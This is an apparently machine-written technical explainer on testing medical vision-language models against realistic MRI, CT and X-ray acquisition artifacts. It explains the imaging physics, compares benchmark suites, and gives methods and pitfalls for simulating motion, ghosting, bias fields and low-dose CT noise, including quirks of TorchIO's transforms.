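# Testing medical vision-language models with realistic MRI, CT and X-ray artifacts

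## Imaging faults, the models and the tests

A medical vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes a medical image and text, usually a question or an instruction, and responds in text. Researchers test these models mainly on two tasks. In medical visual question answering (VQA), the model answers a written question about the image, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, by choosing an option or writing free text. In report generation, it writes the findings of a radiology report.

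The common test collections contain mostly clean images, but hospital images often have faults because patients breathe and fidget, metal implants block X-rays, or a radiographer picks the wrong exposure. An acquisition artifact is a fault caused by the way the machine recorded the image, not by the patient's disease. The possible artifacts depend on the modality, or kind of imaging. To measure an artifact's effect on a model, testers usually add it to a clean image by computer, at a fixed strength, or severity level, and ask the model the same question about both versions. The drop is the score on clean images minus the score on degraded ones.

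### How each machine makes a picture

A plain X-ray, or radiograph, is made by sending X-rays from a tube through the body to a flat detector, which records what gets through. Bone removes more of the beam than muscle does, and air-filled lung removes very little. Along a straight line from tube to detector, the intensity falls from I₀ to I = I₀ · exp(−∫μ ds), where μ, the attenuation coefficient, measures how strongly the tissue at each point removes X-rays. The patient may move during the exposure, which blurs edges, or may lie askew. If too few X-ray photons reach the detector, the image is grainy. Some photons scatter off tissue and land in the wrong place, which adds a grey haze. Hospitals often put a grid of thin lead strips in front of the detector to catch scattered photons, but the grid can leave fine lines in the image. Software then converts the detector readings into grey levels,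 and a poor setting makes the image too dark, too pale or too low in contrast.

Computed tomography (CT) repeats this measurement from many angles around the patient. The set of projections from all the angles is the sinogram, and a computer uses it to calculate the slice of the body that would have produced those projections. Each pixel of the slice therefore depends on readings from every angle, and a bad group of readings can leave a streak across the whole slice. Metal is a common cause, and *State-of-the-Art Imaging Techniques in Metastatic Spinal Cord Compression* traces its streaks mainly to photon starvation and beam hardening. In photon starvation, metal absorbs so much of the beam that few photons reach the detector, and noise dominates the reading. Beam hardening occurs because an X-ray beam contains photons of many energies, and dense material removes the low-energy ones first,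 which raises the mean energy of the rest. The increase varies with angle, depending on how much metal or bone lies in the way, so the projections become inconsistent with one another and dark streaks appear around the implant. Some faults result from deliberately using fewer photons or fewer angles to reduce the patient's radiation dose, which leaves grain or stripes in the slice.

CT images can also go wrong at the display step. The slice consists of numbers in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air about −1,000. A screen cannot show that whole range usefully, so the software maps a limited range, the window, to the grey levels and clips everything outside it. A window 900 units wide and centred on 200 runs from −250 to 650. *Cardiac CT blooming artifacts* shows the same calcified arteries at that setting and at a width of 1,600. It stresses the choice of width because a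 poor one worsens "blooming", in which calcium looks larger than it is. A VLM usually gets the image after this step, when the original values outside the window have already been lost.

In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which uses no X-rays, a strong magnet lines up hydrogen nuclei in the body, a radio pulse disturbs them, and a coil near the patient picks up the radio signal they give off. Additional magnetic fields, which vary from place to place, make the signal's frequency and phase depend on position. The scanner records k-space, a table of spatial frequencies, and a Fourier transform turns it into the image. *Automated Detection of Motion Artefacts in MR Imaging Using Decision Forests* explains that samples near the centre of k-space make up the smooth parts of the image, and samples further out make up the edges. *Swin Transformer and the Unet Architecture to Correct Motion Artifacts*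 points out that a change at a single k-space location affects the entire image.

In the common MRI scheme, the scanner fills k-space line by line. According to *k-Space tutorial*, neighbouring points within a line are recorded microseconds apart, while neighbouring lines are a full repetition time apart, which is much longer. If the patient moves between lines, the lines are inconsistent with each other, which causes blur and ghosts (faint displaced copies of the anatomy) along the phase-encoding direction, the direction in which the lines follow one another. Breathing and heartbeat have the same effect. Movement degrades the image most while the scanner records the central lines, which contain most of the signal energy.

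Other MRI faults come from the hardware. An uneven radio-frequency field makes brightness drift gradually across the image, an error called the bias field. *Recommendations to improve imaging and analysis of brain lesion load and atrophy* notes that scanners partly correct the bias field during acquisition, but that coil arrays and very strong magnets have made it more common and more severe. Radio interference can add stripes. If the scanner cuts off the outer part of k-space, light and dark bands called ringing appear beside sharp edges.

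### What the model does with the picture

A VLM has a vision encoder, a network that cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same format as the tokens that stand for pieces of words. The language model then processes the image tokens and the question as one sequence and produces an answer token by token. No step is designed to separate anatomy from artifact, so a streak changes the patches it crosses and the image tokens made from them.

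Each kind of imaging fault leaves a quite distinct trace in the encoder's output. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive and Calibrate*, stored typical encoder outputs for clean images and for each kind of fault, and could then identify the fault in a new image by finding the stored output closest to the new image's. So information about the fault reaches the model, but this result doesn't show whether the language model uses it when it answers.

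Contrastive models only score how well an image and a text match. BiomedCLIP appears most often in these tests. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) describes the procedure. An image encoder produces a vector v, a text encoder produces a vector t for each candidate description, and the model picks the description with the highest cosine similarity, v·t / (‖v‖‖t‖). Such a model can choose between "normal" and "diseased", but it cannot indicate that the image is unreadable unless that is one of the candidates.

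A fault can turn a right answer into a wrong one by hiding a finding or imitating one. Radiologists know both problems. *Development of a stereoscopic CT metal artifact management algorithm* describes how streaks from dental fillings can obscure tumours of the mouth and throat. *Cardiac CT blooming artifacts* reports a heart scan in which a dark streak between two calcifications looked like soft plaque until software corrected for motion. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, show the same two errors in VLMs. In one example, models that had correctly called an image normal called it diseased once it contained simulated motion. In another, models missed a disease after noise was added.

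An imaging fault can also make a model miss a finding that a human reader can still see. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that found a liver lesion on a clean CT slice but missed it on a version with too few projection angles, although the lesion was still visible. Since nobody can blame a model for missing a lesion that no radiologist could see, this is arguably the error that matters most for testing.

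The reverse problem is a model that barely uses the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that accuracy on the standard VQA collections overstates visual reasoning, because models rely on shortcuts in the text. A model that answers from the wording of the question will lose little accuracy when the image gets worse, so a small drop does not by itself show robustness.

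### From generic corruptions to modality-specific faults

The medical tests take their design from a test on photographs. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) degraded images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 15 ways at five severity levels each. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, covers noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. Most of these have everyday causes, such as fast camera movement, frost on a lens, fog or JPEG compression.

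Hendrycks and Dietterich measure robustness as an average, E[P(f(c(x)) = y)]. This is the probability that a classifier f still gives the right label y to an image x after a corruption c is applied, averaged over corruptions drawn from a set C. Adversarial testing instead looks for the worst small change that an attacker could make. An average over C is informative only if C resembles the faults that the system will encounter in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended their set to approximate what is common in natural images, so it includes snow and fog, which are reasonable choices for a street camera but are not produced by hospital scanners.

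Some generic corruptions also occur in medical images, since radiographs can be noisy, blurred or badly exposed. But generic corruptions are applied to the finished image, whereas many MRI and CT faults enter before reconstruction, which then spreads them across the image in patterns that depend on the anatomy and the scan. Adding noise or blur will not reproduce a fault such as a second, fainter skull outline beside the first. Liu and colleagues give MRI motion as their example of what generic corruptions miss, and Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, name beam hardening in CT and ghosting in MRI.

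*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, June 2024) kept the five severity levels of ImageNet-C but chose the corruptions separately for each of 12 medical datasets, which span nine modalities. Microscope slides got air bubbles and stain deposits, and skin photographs got the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves. The corruptions for chest X-ray and CT were much closer to those in ImageNet-C: JPEG compression, pixelation, four kinds of noise, Gaussian blur, and changes of brightness, contrast and gamma (a non-linear brightness adjustment). The CT corruptions did not include streaks, and the collection had no MRI dataset. The paper tested only classifiers, which assign a label to an image without taking a question as input.

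Imam and colleagues consider MedMNIST-C's low resolution and modality-specific corruptions to be weaknesses, and they apply one generic list of corruptions to every dataset instead. Using one list makes modalities easier to compare, but it leaves out the faults that only a scanner can produce.

### The main test suites

MediMeta-C (Imam and colleagues, May 2025) tests contrastive models on five datasets, none of them MRI or CT, using seven generic corruptions at five severity levels. In their artefact study (November 2025), Cheng and colleagues added weak and strong versions of five faults (bias field, noise, motion, cropping and rotation) to brain MRI, chest X-rays and optical coherence tomography (OCT, a light-based scan of the retina), then asked models whether the image showed disease. RobustMed-Bench (Xu and colleagues, December 2025) combines six image faults in CT, MRI and X-ray with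 five kinds of error in the question's wording. MedQ-Deg (Liu and colleagues, March 2026) tests 40 models on 24,894 question-answer pairs and covers 18 degradations in seven modalities, at strengths that radiologists helped to set. MedFM-Robust (Cui and colleagues, May 2026) has the widest range of faults, with 12 general and 28 medical-specific perturbations across eight modalities, and its tasks include VQA, captioning and outlining structures.

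These suites differ more than their descriptions suggest, and "realistic" is used for many kinds of image fault. Cheng and colleagues include no CT images, and they also apply bias fields to OCT images, although bias fields physically originate in MRI. By MedQ-Deg's own counts, about two thirds of its degraded samples have a general corruption such as low resolution, rotation or Gaussian noise, and only about 29% have a fault specific to CT or MRI.

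Plain X-ray has the poorest coverage of realistic artifacts. MedQ-Deg applies only general corruptions to it, and RobustMed-Bench only patient movement. Xu and colleagues justify that choice by saying that an X-ray exposure is instantaneous and therefore very sensitive to small movements. This seems backwards, since a short exposure leaves the patient less time to move. MedFM-Robust is the exception, with scatter, exposure variation and grid patterns.

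Artifact labels can also mislead. Liu and colleagues describe their MRI ghosting as motion-induced ringing, but *Radon-Guided Wavelet-Domain Attention U-Net for Periodic Artifact Suppression in Brain MRI* attributes ringing mainly to the loss of high frequencies in k-space, which doesn't require motion. For CT with too few angles, Liu and colleagues describe rings, while Xu and colleagues describe regular stripes. Comparisons across test suites should therefore match artifacts by the operation that the testers applied to the image, not by name.

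The table lists the main faults that the suites cover in the three modalities.

| Modality | Fault | Cause | Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | Motion and ghosting | Movement, breathing or heartbeat between k-space lines | Blur and faint displaced copies |
| MRI | Bias field | Uneven radio-frequency field | Slow, false change of brightness |
| MRI | Undersampling | Scanner records only part of k-space to save time | Overlapping or ghost-like copies |
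| MRI | Aliasing | Field of view smaller than the body part | Anatomy folded over onto itself |
| MRI | Banding | Radio interference | Regular stripes |
| CT | Metal streaks | Photon starvation and beam hardening | Bright and dark streaks around metal |
| CT | Cupping | Beam hardening in the body | Centre of an even region too dark |
| CT | Low-dose noise | Too few photons | Grain that drowns faint contrasts |
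| CT | Sparse view or limited angle | Too few projection angles, or a missing range of them | Stripes, streaks and shadows |
| X-ray | Bad exposure | Wrong exposure or grey-level setting | Too dark, too pale or too flat |
| X-ray | Scatter | Photons that tissue deflects | Grey haze, weak contrast |
| X-ray | Grid pattern | Lead strips in front of the detector | Fine regular lines |
| X-ray | Movement or rotation | Patient moves or lies askew | Blurred edges or a tilted picture |

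## Simulating MRI motion, ghosting and bias fields

Most test collections contain images but no raw scanner data. To simulate motion, ghosting or undersampling realistically, testers therefore apply a Fourier transform to a clean slice to get an approximate k-space, alter the lines that the fault would have altered in the scanner, and transform the result back into an image. Aliasing and bias fields are simpler to simulate because testers can apply them directly to the image.

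The calculations below use one column of the image, taken along the phase-encoding direction. Let f(y) be the brightness at pixel y of the column's N pixels. The value on k-space line k is F(k) = Σ f(y) · exp(−2πi·ky/N), with k running from −N/2 to N/2 − 1. Line 0 is the centre of k-space.

### Motion

If the patient's head moves by d pixels along the column, the image becomes f(y − d) and line k becomes F(k) · exp(−2πi·kd/N). The strength of each line stays the same, but its phase changes in proportion to k, which is called a phase ramp. With 256 pixels and a shift of 4, the phase error is about 6° on line 1, 56° on line 10 and 180° on line 32. Lines recorded before the movement lack the ramp and lines recorded after it have the ramp, but the reconstruction combines them as if the head had stayed in one position.

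A movement before the first line or after the last does no damage, because every line still records the head in the same position. The damage is greatest when the head moves while the scanner is recording the central lines, since they hold most of the signal. For an object with sharp edges, the signal's amplitude falls off roughly as 1/k, so the fifth line from the centre is about 20 times as strong as the hundredth. Suppose the scanner records the lines in order, from one edge of k-space to the other, and the head shifts by 4 pixels. Under the 1/k assumption, a movement halfway through the scan causes about 20 times as much squared error in the image as one three quarters of the way through.

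If the head moves a quarter of the way through the scan, it is already in its new position when the scanner reaches the central lines, unlike with the late movement. The image therefore looks almost clean but sits in a different place. In a paired test, a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the clean image will then show a large difference that is mostly displacement. Simple formulas for the displacement are unreliable (a brief movement around the centre may not displace the image at all), so it is safer to align the two images after the simulation.

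Rotation has no such simple phase factor. Rotating an image rotates its k-space by the same angle, so a 5° turn moves a point 100 samples from the centre by about 9 samples. Lines that the scanner records after the turn cut across the original k-space at a slant, covering some parts twice and missing others. The easiest way to simulate this is to rotate the image itself and take lines from both versions:

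1. Choose the phase-encoding direction and the moment of the movement.
2. Rotate and shift the clean image to make a moved copy.
3. Apply the Fourier transform to both images.
4. Build a new k-space, with the lines before the movement from the clean image and the later lines from the moved copy.
5. Apply the inverse transform, take the magnitude, and align the result with the clean image.

*Res-MoCoDiff*, which presents a method for removing motion artifacts from brain MRI, uses a variant of this procedure. It picks random slabs of three to seven neighbouring lines and disturbs them with rotations of ±7° and shifts of ±5 mm. It varies the severity by disturbing 7, 10 or 15 lines. This is closer to the motion of a patient who twitches and returns to the old position. A single break in k-space better represents a patient who settles into a new one.

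### Ghosting

Ghosts appear when an error repeats regularly from line to line. Suppose the error multiplies line k by a weight w(k) that repeats every n lines. Any such weight is a sum of n waves, w(k) = Σ cₘ · exp(2πi·mk/n), with m from 0 to n − 1. Each wave is a phase ramp, which shifts the image. The reconstructed column is Σ cₘ · f(y + mN/n), which is n copies of the anatomy spaced N/n pixels apart. The strength of the main image, c₀, is the average of the weights.

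The simplest case has n = 2. If odd lines have 0.8 of their proper strength and even lines are intact, then w(k) = 0.9 + 0.1 · (−1)ᵏ. The main image falls to 0.9 of its brightness, and a copy of strength 0.1 appears half a field of view away. In a 256-pixel column, a pixel of brightness 200 falls to 180 and adds 20 to the pixel 128 places away. Echo-planar imaging, a fast method that records alternate lines in opposite directions, is prone to this half-field ghost.

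If the even lines are the weak ones instead, the copy has a strength of −0.1. It darkens any tissue it overlaps, but it still looks bright over dark air because scanners normally display the magnitude of the signal.

Breathing causes ghosts in the same way. If a patient breathes every 4 seconds and the scanner records a line every half second, the error repeats every 8 lines and the nearest ghosts lie an eighth of the field of view away on either side. But breathing shifts the anatomy rather than just weakening the lines, and the phase error from a shift grows with k, so the ghosts reproduce edges more strongly than uniform areas. To simulate this, a tester can give each line the phase ramp for a shift of d(k) = A · sin(2πk/n), where A is the size of the movement in pixels and n is the number of lines per breath. Scaling the lines is a better model when the signal's brightness pulsates, as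 it can in blood vessels.

### Bias fields

A bias field b multiplies the clean image pixel by pixel. Testers usually set b to the exponential of a smooth function, commonly a low-order polynomial, so that b stays positive. For example, if x and y run from −1 to 1 across the image and b = exp(0.4x − 0.3y²), then b is 1 at the centre, 1.49 at the middle of the right edge, 0.67 at the middle of the left edge and 0.50 in the two left corners.

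If white matter has a brightness of 110 and grey matter 80 in the clean slice, this field raises grey matter near the right edge to 119 and lowers white matter near the left edge to 74. Grey matter on the right then looks brighter than white matter on the left, the reverse of their order in the clean slice. Neighbouring tissues keep their brightness ratio, and edges stay sharp. The field should therefore affect questions about an organ's outline less than questions that depend on comparing brightness across the picture, such as whether one hemisphere looks abnormally bright.

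Applying a bias field to an 8-bit image can saturate bright areas. Pixel values cannot exceed 255, so a factor of 1.49 turns everything above 171 pure white. This loss of detail comes from the file format, not the bias field. Testers can avoid it by working in floating point and rescaling the whole image before saving it.

### Undersampling, aliasing and banding

To simulate undersampling, a tester sets some k-space lines to zero. If every second line is zero, the derivation above gives a main image of strength 0.5 and a ghost of equal strength half a field of view away. Skipping lines at random spreads the error out, so it looks more like noise. Both methods produce harsher artifacts than clinicians would normally see, because scanners that skip lines on purpose fill in the missing data using the differences between their receiver coils or a neural network, and a plain inverse transform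 doesn't fill it in.

Aliasing, the fold-over of anatomy from outside the field of view, usually shows along the phase-encoding direction. A tester can simulate it directly on the image, without k-space data. To reduce a 256-row field of view to 192 rows, the tester cuts 32 rows from the top and 32 from the bottom, then adds the top strip to the last 32 remaining rows and the bottom strip to the first 32. The artifact is visible only if the strips contain tissue, so an image with wide black margins needs a larger cut.

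Several unrelated faults are called banding. MRI physicists usually use the term for dark bands in balanced steady-state free precession, a fast technique common in heart imaging. Where the magnetic field is slightly off, the nuclei turn by an extra angle between radio pulses, and the signal drops sharply when that angle reaches half a turn. With pulses 4 milliseconds apart, this happens where the field is off by 125 Hz and at every further 250 Hz. The bands follow the contours of the magnetic field, so they are often curved, and they are closer together near air and metal.

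RobustMed-Bench includes "banding", a stripe pattern that Xu and colleagues attribute to radio interference. A short burst of interference can corrupt a single k-space sample, which adds a wave across the whole image. If the sample lies 16 lines from the centre of k-space, the stripes in a 256-pixel image are 16 pixels apart. TorchIO's *RandomSpike* simulates this fault, also known as the herringbone or corduroy artifact. Steady interference at one frequency usually produces a single bright line instead.

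However, the paper that Xu and colleagues cite for banding, *MRI Banding Removal via Adversarial Training* (Defazio, Murrell and Recht, 2020), deals with streaks that appear when a neural network reconstructs an image from undersampled data. These streaks are strongest where the signal is weak, and they come from the reconstruction, not from radio interference. A result for "banding" is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers report which operation they applied.

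### TorchIO's transforms

TorchIO is an open-source Python library for preparing 3D medical images, and Liu and colleagues list it among the tools they used for MedQ-Deg. In July 2026, its stable release was version 1, and version 2 was an experimental pre-release. The two versions differ enough that testers should report which one they used.

| Fault | Operation in version 1 | Defaults in version 1 | Change in version 2 |
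|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Fills segments of k-space from moved copies of the image | Up to 10° and 10 mm either way, 2 movements | Shift in voxels instead of mm; random k-space axis |
| Ghosting | Multiplies every nth k-space plane by 1 − s, then restores the centre | n from 4 to 10, s from 0.5 to 1, random axis | n = 4 and s = 0, so no effect by default |
| Bias field | Multiplies by the exponential of a polynomial | Order 3, coefficients from −0.5 to 0.5 | Exponential of a smoothed random field, standard deviation 0.5 |

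TorchIO's *RandomMotion* transform follows Shaw, Sudre and colleagues (2019), who created motion artifacts from clean scans in *MRI k-Space Motion Artefact Augmentation* to make neural networks more robust. The tester can set the ranges of rotation and shift, the number of movements and the interpolation method, but not when each movement occurs. Users in a GitHub discussion noted that the strength of the artifact seems to depend mostly on this timing.

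TorchIO's version 1 code always fills the segment containing the centre of k-space from the unmoved image, which helps keep the result aligned with the original. By default, it simulates two movements, about one third and two thirds of the way through the scan. Each can shift by up to a tenth of the scan, so at least the middle 13% of k-space is unaffected by motion. A single movement can fall right at the centre, so it may do more harm than two. For a fixed severity level, the companion class *Motion* is better because it accepts exact rotations, shifts and times.

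Single slices have a worse problem. The version 1 code divides k-space only along the third axis of the array, and a 2D picture has a length of 1 along that axis. With the default settings, the whole output therefore comes from one moved copy. The picture is rotated and shifted but otherwise clean, with no ghosts or motion blur, so a test on such pictures only measures tolerance to rotation. *Standardize Axes in Random Transforms. Add Random Axis to RandomMotion*, by the contributor blakedewey, proposed a fix, but a maintainer moved it back to draft in June 2025. Testers with 2D pictures are better off writing the five steps above in a few lines of their own code.

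In whole volumes, if the third axis runs from slice to slice, the ghosts also spread in that direction, so each slice shows faint traces of other slices instead of displaced copies of itself. Reordering the axes before the transform solves this.

TorchIO simulates ghosting by scaling every nth line, so the derivation above applies. Before the code restores the centre, the main image has strength 1 − s/n, and each of the n − 1 ghosts has strength s/n. The default ranges allow ghost strengths from 0.05 (s = 0.5, n = 10) to 0.25 (s = 1, n = 4), so images with the same ghosting label can differ fivefold in ghost strength. For a given s, increasing the number of ghosts makes each one fainter. The code also returns the real part of the result instead of the magnitude, so parts of a ghost over air can be negative and appear black when the tester saves the image. Taking the absolute value before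 saving keeps them visible.

In TorchIO version 2, *Ghosting* leaves images unchanged and issues a warning unless the tester sets the intensity. TorchIO's *Migrating from v1 to v2* explains that users must now request randomness. If a tester only renames the transform and overlooks the warning, the test would compare clean images with clean images, and the model would appear perfectly robust to ghosting.

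The bias-field transform has a similar problem with uneven strength. TorchIO version 1 draws 20 random coefficients for a volume, of which 10 affect a single slice. All 10 contribute at the corners of the slice, where a typical draw brightens or darkens the image by a factor of about 2.5. Only the constant term affects the centre, and it makes the whole slice lighter or darker. Some draws are barely visible and others are extreme, so a test with fixed severity levels should use fixed coefficients. Version 2's *BiasField* starts from a coarse grid of random numbers, enlarges it to the size of the image and takes the exponential. Its default of 0.5 is the spread of those random numbers, so it isn't comparable with the 0.5 in version 1.

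The MedQ-Deg project page lists 936 samples with a bias field, 672 with undersampling and 352 with ghosting, together about 10% of the degraded samples. The benchmark's motion categories are rotation, movement and motion blur, and it applies them to every modality. None of them is described as movement between k-space lines, the fault that Liu and colleagues themselves cite as missing from generic corruptions.

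### Limits of a finished slice

A Fourier transform of a finished image only approximates what the scanner recorded. The displayed image keeps the magnitude of the signal but discards its phase, which affects how a ghost combines with the tissue it overlaps. In a real scan the two may add in one place and cancel in another, while in a simulation from a magnitude image they combine more uniformly. Modern scanners also record with many coils at once, each most sensitive to the tissue next to it, so a real ghost can be stronger on one side of the image than on the other.

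Many picture files contain letters, scale bars or borders that software added after the scan. A k-space operation will ghost these too, which no scanner would do. Cropping also changes where ghosts land, because they appear at fixed fractions of the field of view. In a picture cropped tightly around the head, a half-field ghost lands much closer to the head than it would have in the original. Before applying the operation, testers should remove the added markings and pad the picture to a plausible field of view.

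When a patient nods, tissue moves into and out of an axial (horizontal) slice, but the slice alone contains no information about the tissue that enters. Motion simulated from a single 2D slice is therefore limited to shifts and rotations within its plane. If the whole volume is available, it is better to simulate the motion in 3D and then extract the slices.

Finally, the ghosts have to run along a plausible phase-encoding direction. The scanner file normally records this direction, but a PNG or JPEG copy does not. In axial slices of the abdomen, it is usually front to back, so breathing ghosts that run from left to right would look wrong to a radiologist. In brain scans, both directions occur. TorchIO's ghosting transform picks an axis at random by default, so testers should set the axis and keep it the same at every severity level.

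### Real scans of people who moved

The best check on simulated motion is real scans of the same people, both still and moving. *Movement-related artefacts (MR-ART) dataset* (Nárai, Hermann and colleagues, 2022) provides such scans for 148 healthy adults. *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI and its impact on cortical morphometry* describes the protocol. Each person had three scans: one lying still, one nodding five times on cue, and one nodding ten times on cue. Two neuroradiologists rated each scan as good, of limited clinical use or unusable, without knowing which scan was which.

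A large limitation of MR-ART for testing VLMs is that all the participants were healthy. It can show whether real motion makes a model report a disease that isn't there, but not whether motion makes it miss one. It also has no questions, so testers would have to write them. The participants moved by nodding, so simulating their motion faithfully requires the 3D volume, or at least sagittal slices (side views), where a nod stays within the plane.

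Raw multi-coil k-space data from knee and brain scans is available separately in fastMRI, a public collection from New York University and Facebook AI Research. An add-on called fastMRI+ marks findings on many of the images. With these, a tester can alter the lines that the scanner recorded, keep the phase and coil information, and ask the model about real disease. The motion would still be simulated. *Swin Transformer and the Unet Architecture to Correct Motion Artifacts* notes that pairs of k-space data with and without motion are hard to obtain, which is why most correction methods learn from synthetic examples.

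It is uncertain how closely simulated motion matches real motion. Simulations reproduce the main mechanism, in which inconsistent k-space lines cause blur and ghosts. But most assume that the head jumps instantly between positions and stays still the rest of the time, while a real nod continues as the scanner acquires many lines. Movement also changes the magnetic field around the head and the head's position relative to the coils. The MR-ART scans also used parallel imaging, which fills in skipped lines from coil data and can further alter the artifact.

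Liu and colleagues say they validated their simulated degradations against real clinical ones, but their set doesn't appear to include k-space motion, so even a good match wouldn't show that simulated k-space motion is realistic. *Res-MoCoDiff* and the head-motion study both train on simulated artifacts and test on MR-ART, and a VLM test could use a similar design. Testers would ask the same questions about the still scan, the two nodding scans and a copy of the still scan with simulated motion that radiologists rate as poor as the nodding scans. If the model makes similar errors on the real and simulated motion scans, the simulation is probably good enough for that kind of question.

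## Simulating low-dose noise and metal streaks in CT

A CT scanner computes each slice from a sinogram, so testers have to add realistic faults to the sinogram. They project a clean slice to get an approximate sinogram, change the readings as a weaker beam or an implant would, and reconstruct the slice. The result depends on how many photons get through the body, so the calculation needs real attenuation values. Most question-answering datasets store CT slices as ordinary 8-bit pictures, which lack these values, and this causes the most serious errors in CT simulation.

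### Low-dose noise

With original CT values, the procedure has five steps:

1. Convert Hounsfield units (HU) to attenuation with μ = μ_w · (1 + HU/1000), where μ_w, the attenuation of water, is about 0.2 per centimetre. Set negative results to zero.
2. Project the slice from about 1,000 angles. Each reading is a line integral p, the sum of μ over the pixels on the ray, multiplied by the pixel size in centimetres.
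3. Compute the expected photon count N = N₀ · exp(−p), where N₀ is the count with no patient in the way. Draw a random count from a Poisson distribution with this mean, and add Gaussian noise for the detector's electronics.
4. Raise very low counts to a small positive floor, then take p = ln(N₀/N).
5. Reconstruct the slice by filtered back-projection, convert it to HU, and apply the window last.

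*A Comparative Analysis of CT Degradation for LDCT Nodule Classification using Radiomics* (Liu, Corino and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this procedure as its simplest method because it is quick and requires few details about the scanner.

The pixel size in step 2 is easy to forget because many software functions assume that pixels are one unit wide. If the real pixels are 0.7 mm wide, p comes out about 14 times too large and practically no photons reach the detector. Projecting and reconstructing a slice also softens it slightly, even without added noise. In a paired test, the clean picture should therefore go through the same steps without the noise. Otherwise, the drop includes the effect of this blur.

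Poisson counts with mean N vary by about √N. Because p = ln(N₀/N), a small error ΔN in the count changes p by −ΔN/N, so the noise in p is about √N/N = 1/√N. If N₀ is 100,000 and p is 5, which corresponds to about 25 cm of water, about 674 photons arrive and the noise in p is 0.039. At a quarter of the dose, 168 photons arrive and the noise doubles to 0.077. *A GPU Tool for Efficient, Accurate, and Realistic Simulation* (2012) confirms the square-root rule on a test object, where the measured noise rose linearly with 1/√mAs (mAs is the tube current multiplied by the exposure time).

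The patient's size matters as much as the dose. A ray that crosses the pelvis from side to side may pass through 40 cm of tissue, which gives a p of about 8. Only 34 of the 100,000 photons arrive, and the noise is 0.17, more than four times that of the 25 cm path.

Electronic noise with variance σ² raises the noise in p to √(N + σ²)/N. *Low-Dose CT Denoising via Sinogram Inner-Structure Transformer* (2022) sets σ² to the equivalent of 10 photons. At that value, the noise in p rises by less than 1% when N is 674 photons but by 41% when N is 10. Electronic noise therefore matters mainly at very low doses and behind thick or dense parts of the body.

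At such low counts, some simulated readings fall to zero or below, where the logarithm is undefined. *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Regularized Reconstruction Methods for Low-Dose Computed Tomography* (2026) avoids this with a lower bound on the detected signal, as in step 4. Testers should report this bound along with N₀ because it affects the image. With N₀ at 25,000, a bound of one photon limits p to 10.1, while a bound of 0.001 lets p reach 17, and every reading that high leaves a harsh streak.

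N₀ alone does not indicate a dose. *Low-Dose CT Denoising via Sinogram Inner-Structure Transformer* uses 100,000 for a normal-dose scan, whereas *Sharpness-aware Low dose CT denoising using conditional generative adversarial network* (2017) uses 100,000 for the highest of its four simulated dose levels and 10,000 for the lowest. Calibrating N₀ against real scans is better. *Assessing radiomics feature stability with simulated CT acquisitions* (2022) does this by comparing noise in simulated images with noise in real scans of a test object at doses of 1 and 10 milligray. Testers without a test object can match the noise in a uniform organ such as the liver.

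### Why Gaussian pixel noise is a poor substitute

Generic robustness tests add an independent random number to each pixel. In CT, each ray's measurement has a random error, which reconstruction spreads along the ray's whole path. The filter in filtered back-projection also adds a weaker line of opposite sign on either side. These lines merge into grain when the errors are similar in size in every direction, but remain visible as streaks when one direction is much noisier than the others. Such streaks appear at the shoulders and pelvis, where sideways rays pass through the most tissue.

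CT noise is usually strongest near the centre of the body and weakest near the skin, whereas Gaussian pixel noise is equally strong everywhere, including in the air around the patient. With the smooth reconstruction settings common for soft tissue, CT noise also has a coarser grain, several pixels wide. When a VLM shrinks the image before encoding it, much of the pixel-by-pixel noise averages out, but coarser grain usually survives better. The model can therefore receive quite different inputs from two images with the same noise level per pixel.

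Testers who have a full-dose and a low-dose scan of the same patient can get the right noise texture without a sinogram. *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics* (2026) subtracts the full-dose image from a 10% dose image to isolate the noise, then rescales the noise and adds it to the full-dose image. Noise variance is inversely proportional to dose, so the extra variance at a dose fraction D is proportional to 1/D − 1. The scale factor is therefore √(3/9), or 0.58, for 25% of the dose and √(19/9), or 1.45, for 5%. The result keeps the streaks and noise correlations of the low-dose image, but probably has too little electronic noise at the lowest doses.

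### Allowing for the noise already in the scan

A clean scan already contains some noise. If a tester draws new Poisson counts from it at a quarter of the dose, the result has both the original noise and the full noise of a quarter-dose scan. In the example with 674 photons, the total noise is √(0.039² + 0.077²), or 0.086, which is 12% higher than the correct value of 0.077.

Yu and colleagues derived a formula that adds only the missing noise, and Liu, Corino and colleagues reproduce it. With N_A = N₀ · exp(−P_A) for the photon count at full dose, it can be written as

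P_B = P_A + x · √[ (1 − a)/a · 1/N_A · (1 + (1 + a)/a · N_e/N_A) ]

P_A is the original reading, P_B is the simulated one, a is the fraction of the dose, N_e is the electronic noise in photon equivalents, and x is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The first part is the difference between the variance at the lower dose, 1/(a·N_A), and the variance already present, 1/N_A. The bracket adds the electronic noise. For a quarter of the dose and no electronic noise, the added noise is √(3/674), or 0.067. Combined with the original 0.039, this gives 0.077, the expected noise at that dose.

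The validated method works on the scanner's raw data and accounts for automatic changes in tube current during the scan and for the bowtie filter, a shaped piece of metal that weakens the beam towards the edges of the patient. Liu, Corino and colleagues note that researchers often can't get the raw data or the scanner settings. *Low-Dose CT Denoising via Sinogram Inner-Structure Transformer* instead applies the formula to projections computed from finished spine images, at 5%, 10% and 20% of the normal dose. This compromise is reasonable but approximate, because the original reconstruction has already smoothed and reshaped the noise.

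The formula also fails at very low doses. According to *Learned denoising with simulated and experimental low-dose CT data* (Kiss, Biguri and colleagues, 2024), Yu and colleagues considered their own method unable to simulate such scans because the artifacts of photon starvation are too complicated. Kiss, Biguri and colleagues also point out that manufacturers apply non-linear filters to the measured data to counter these artifacts. A simulation without such filters may therefore look worse than a hospital image at the same dose. Many current scanners also reconstruct images iteratively or with neural networks, which give smoother noise than filtered back-projection.

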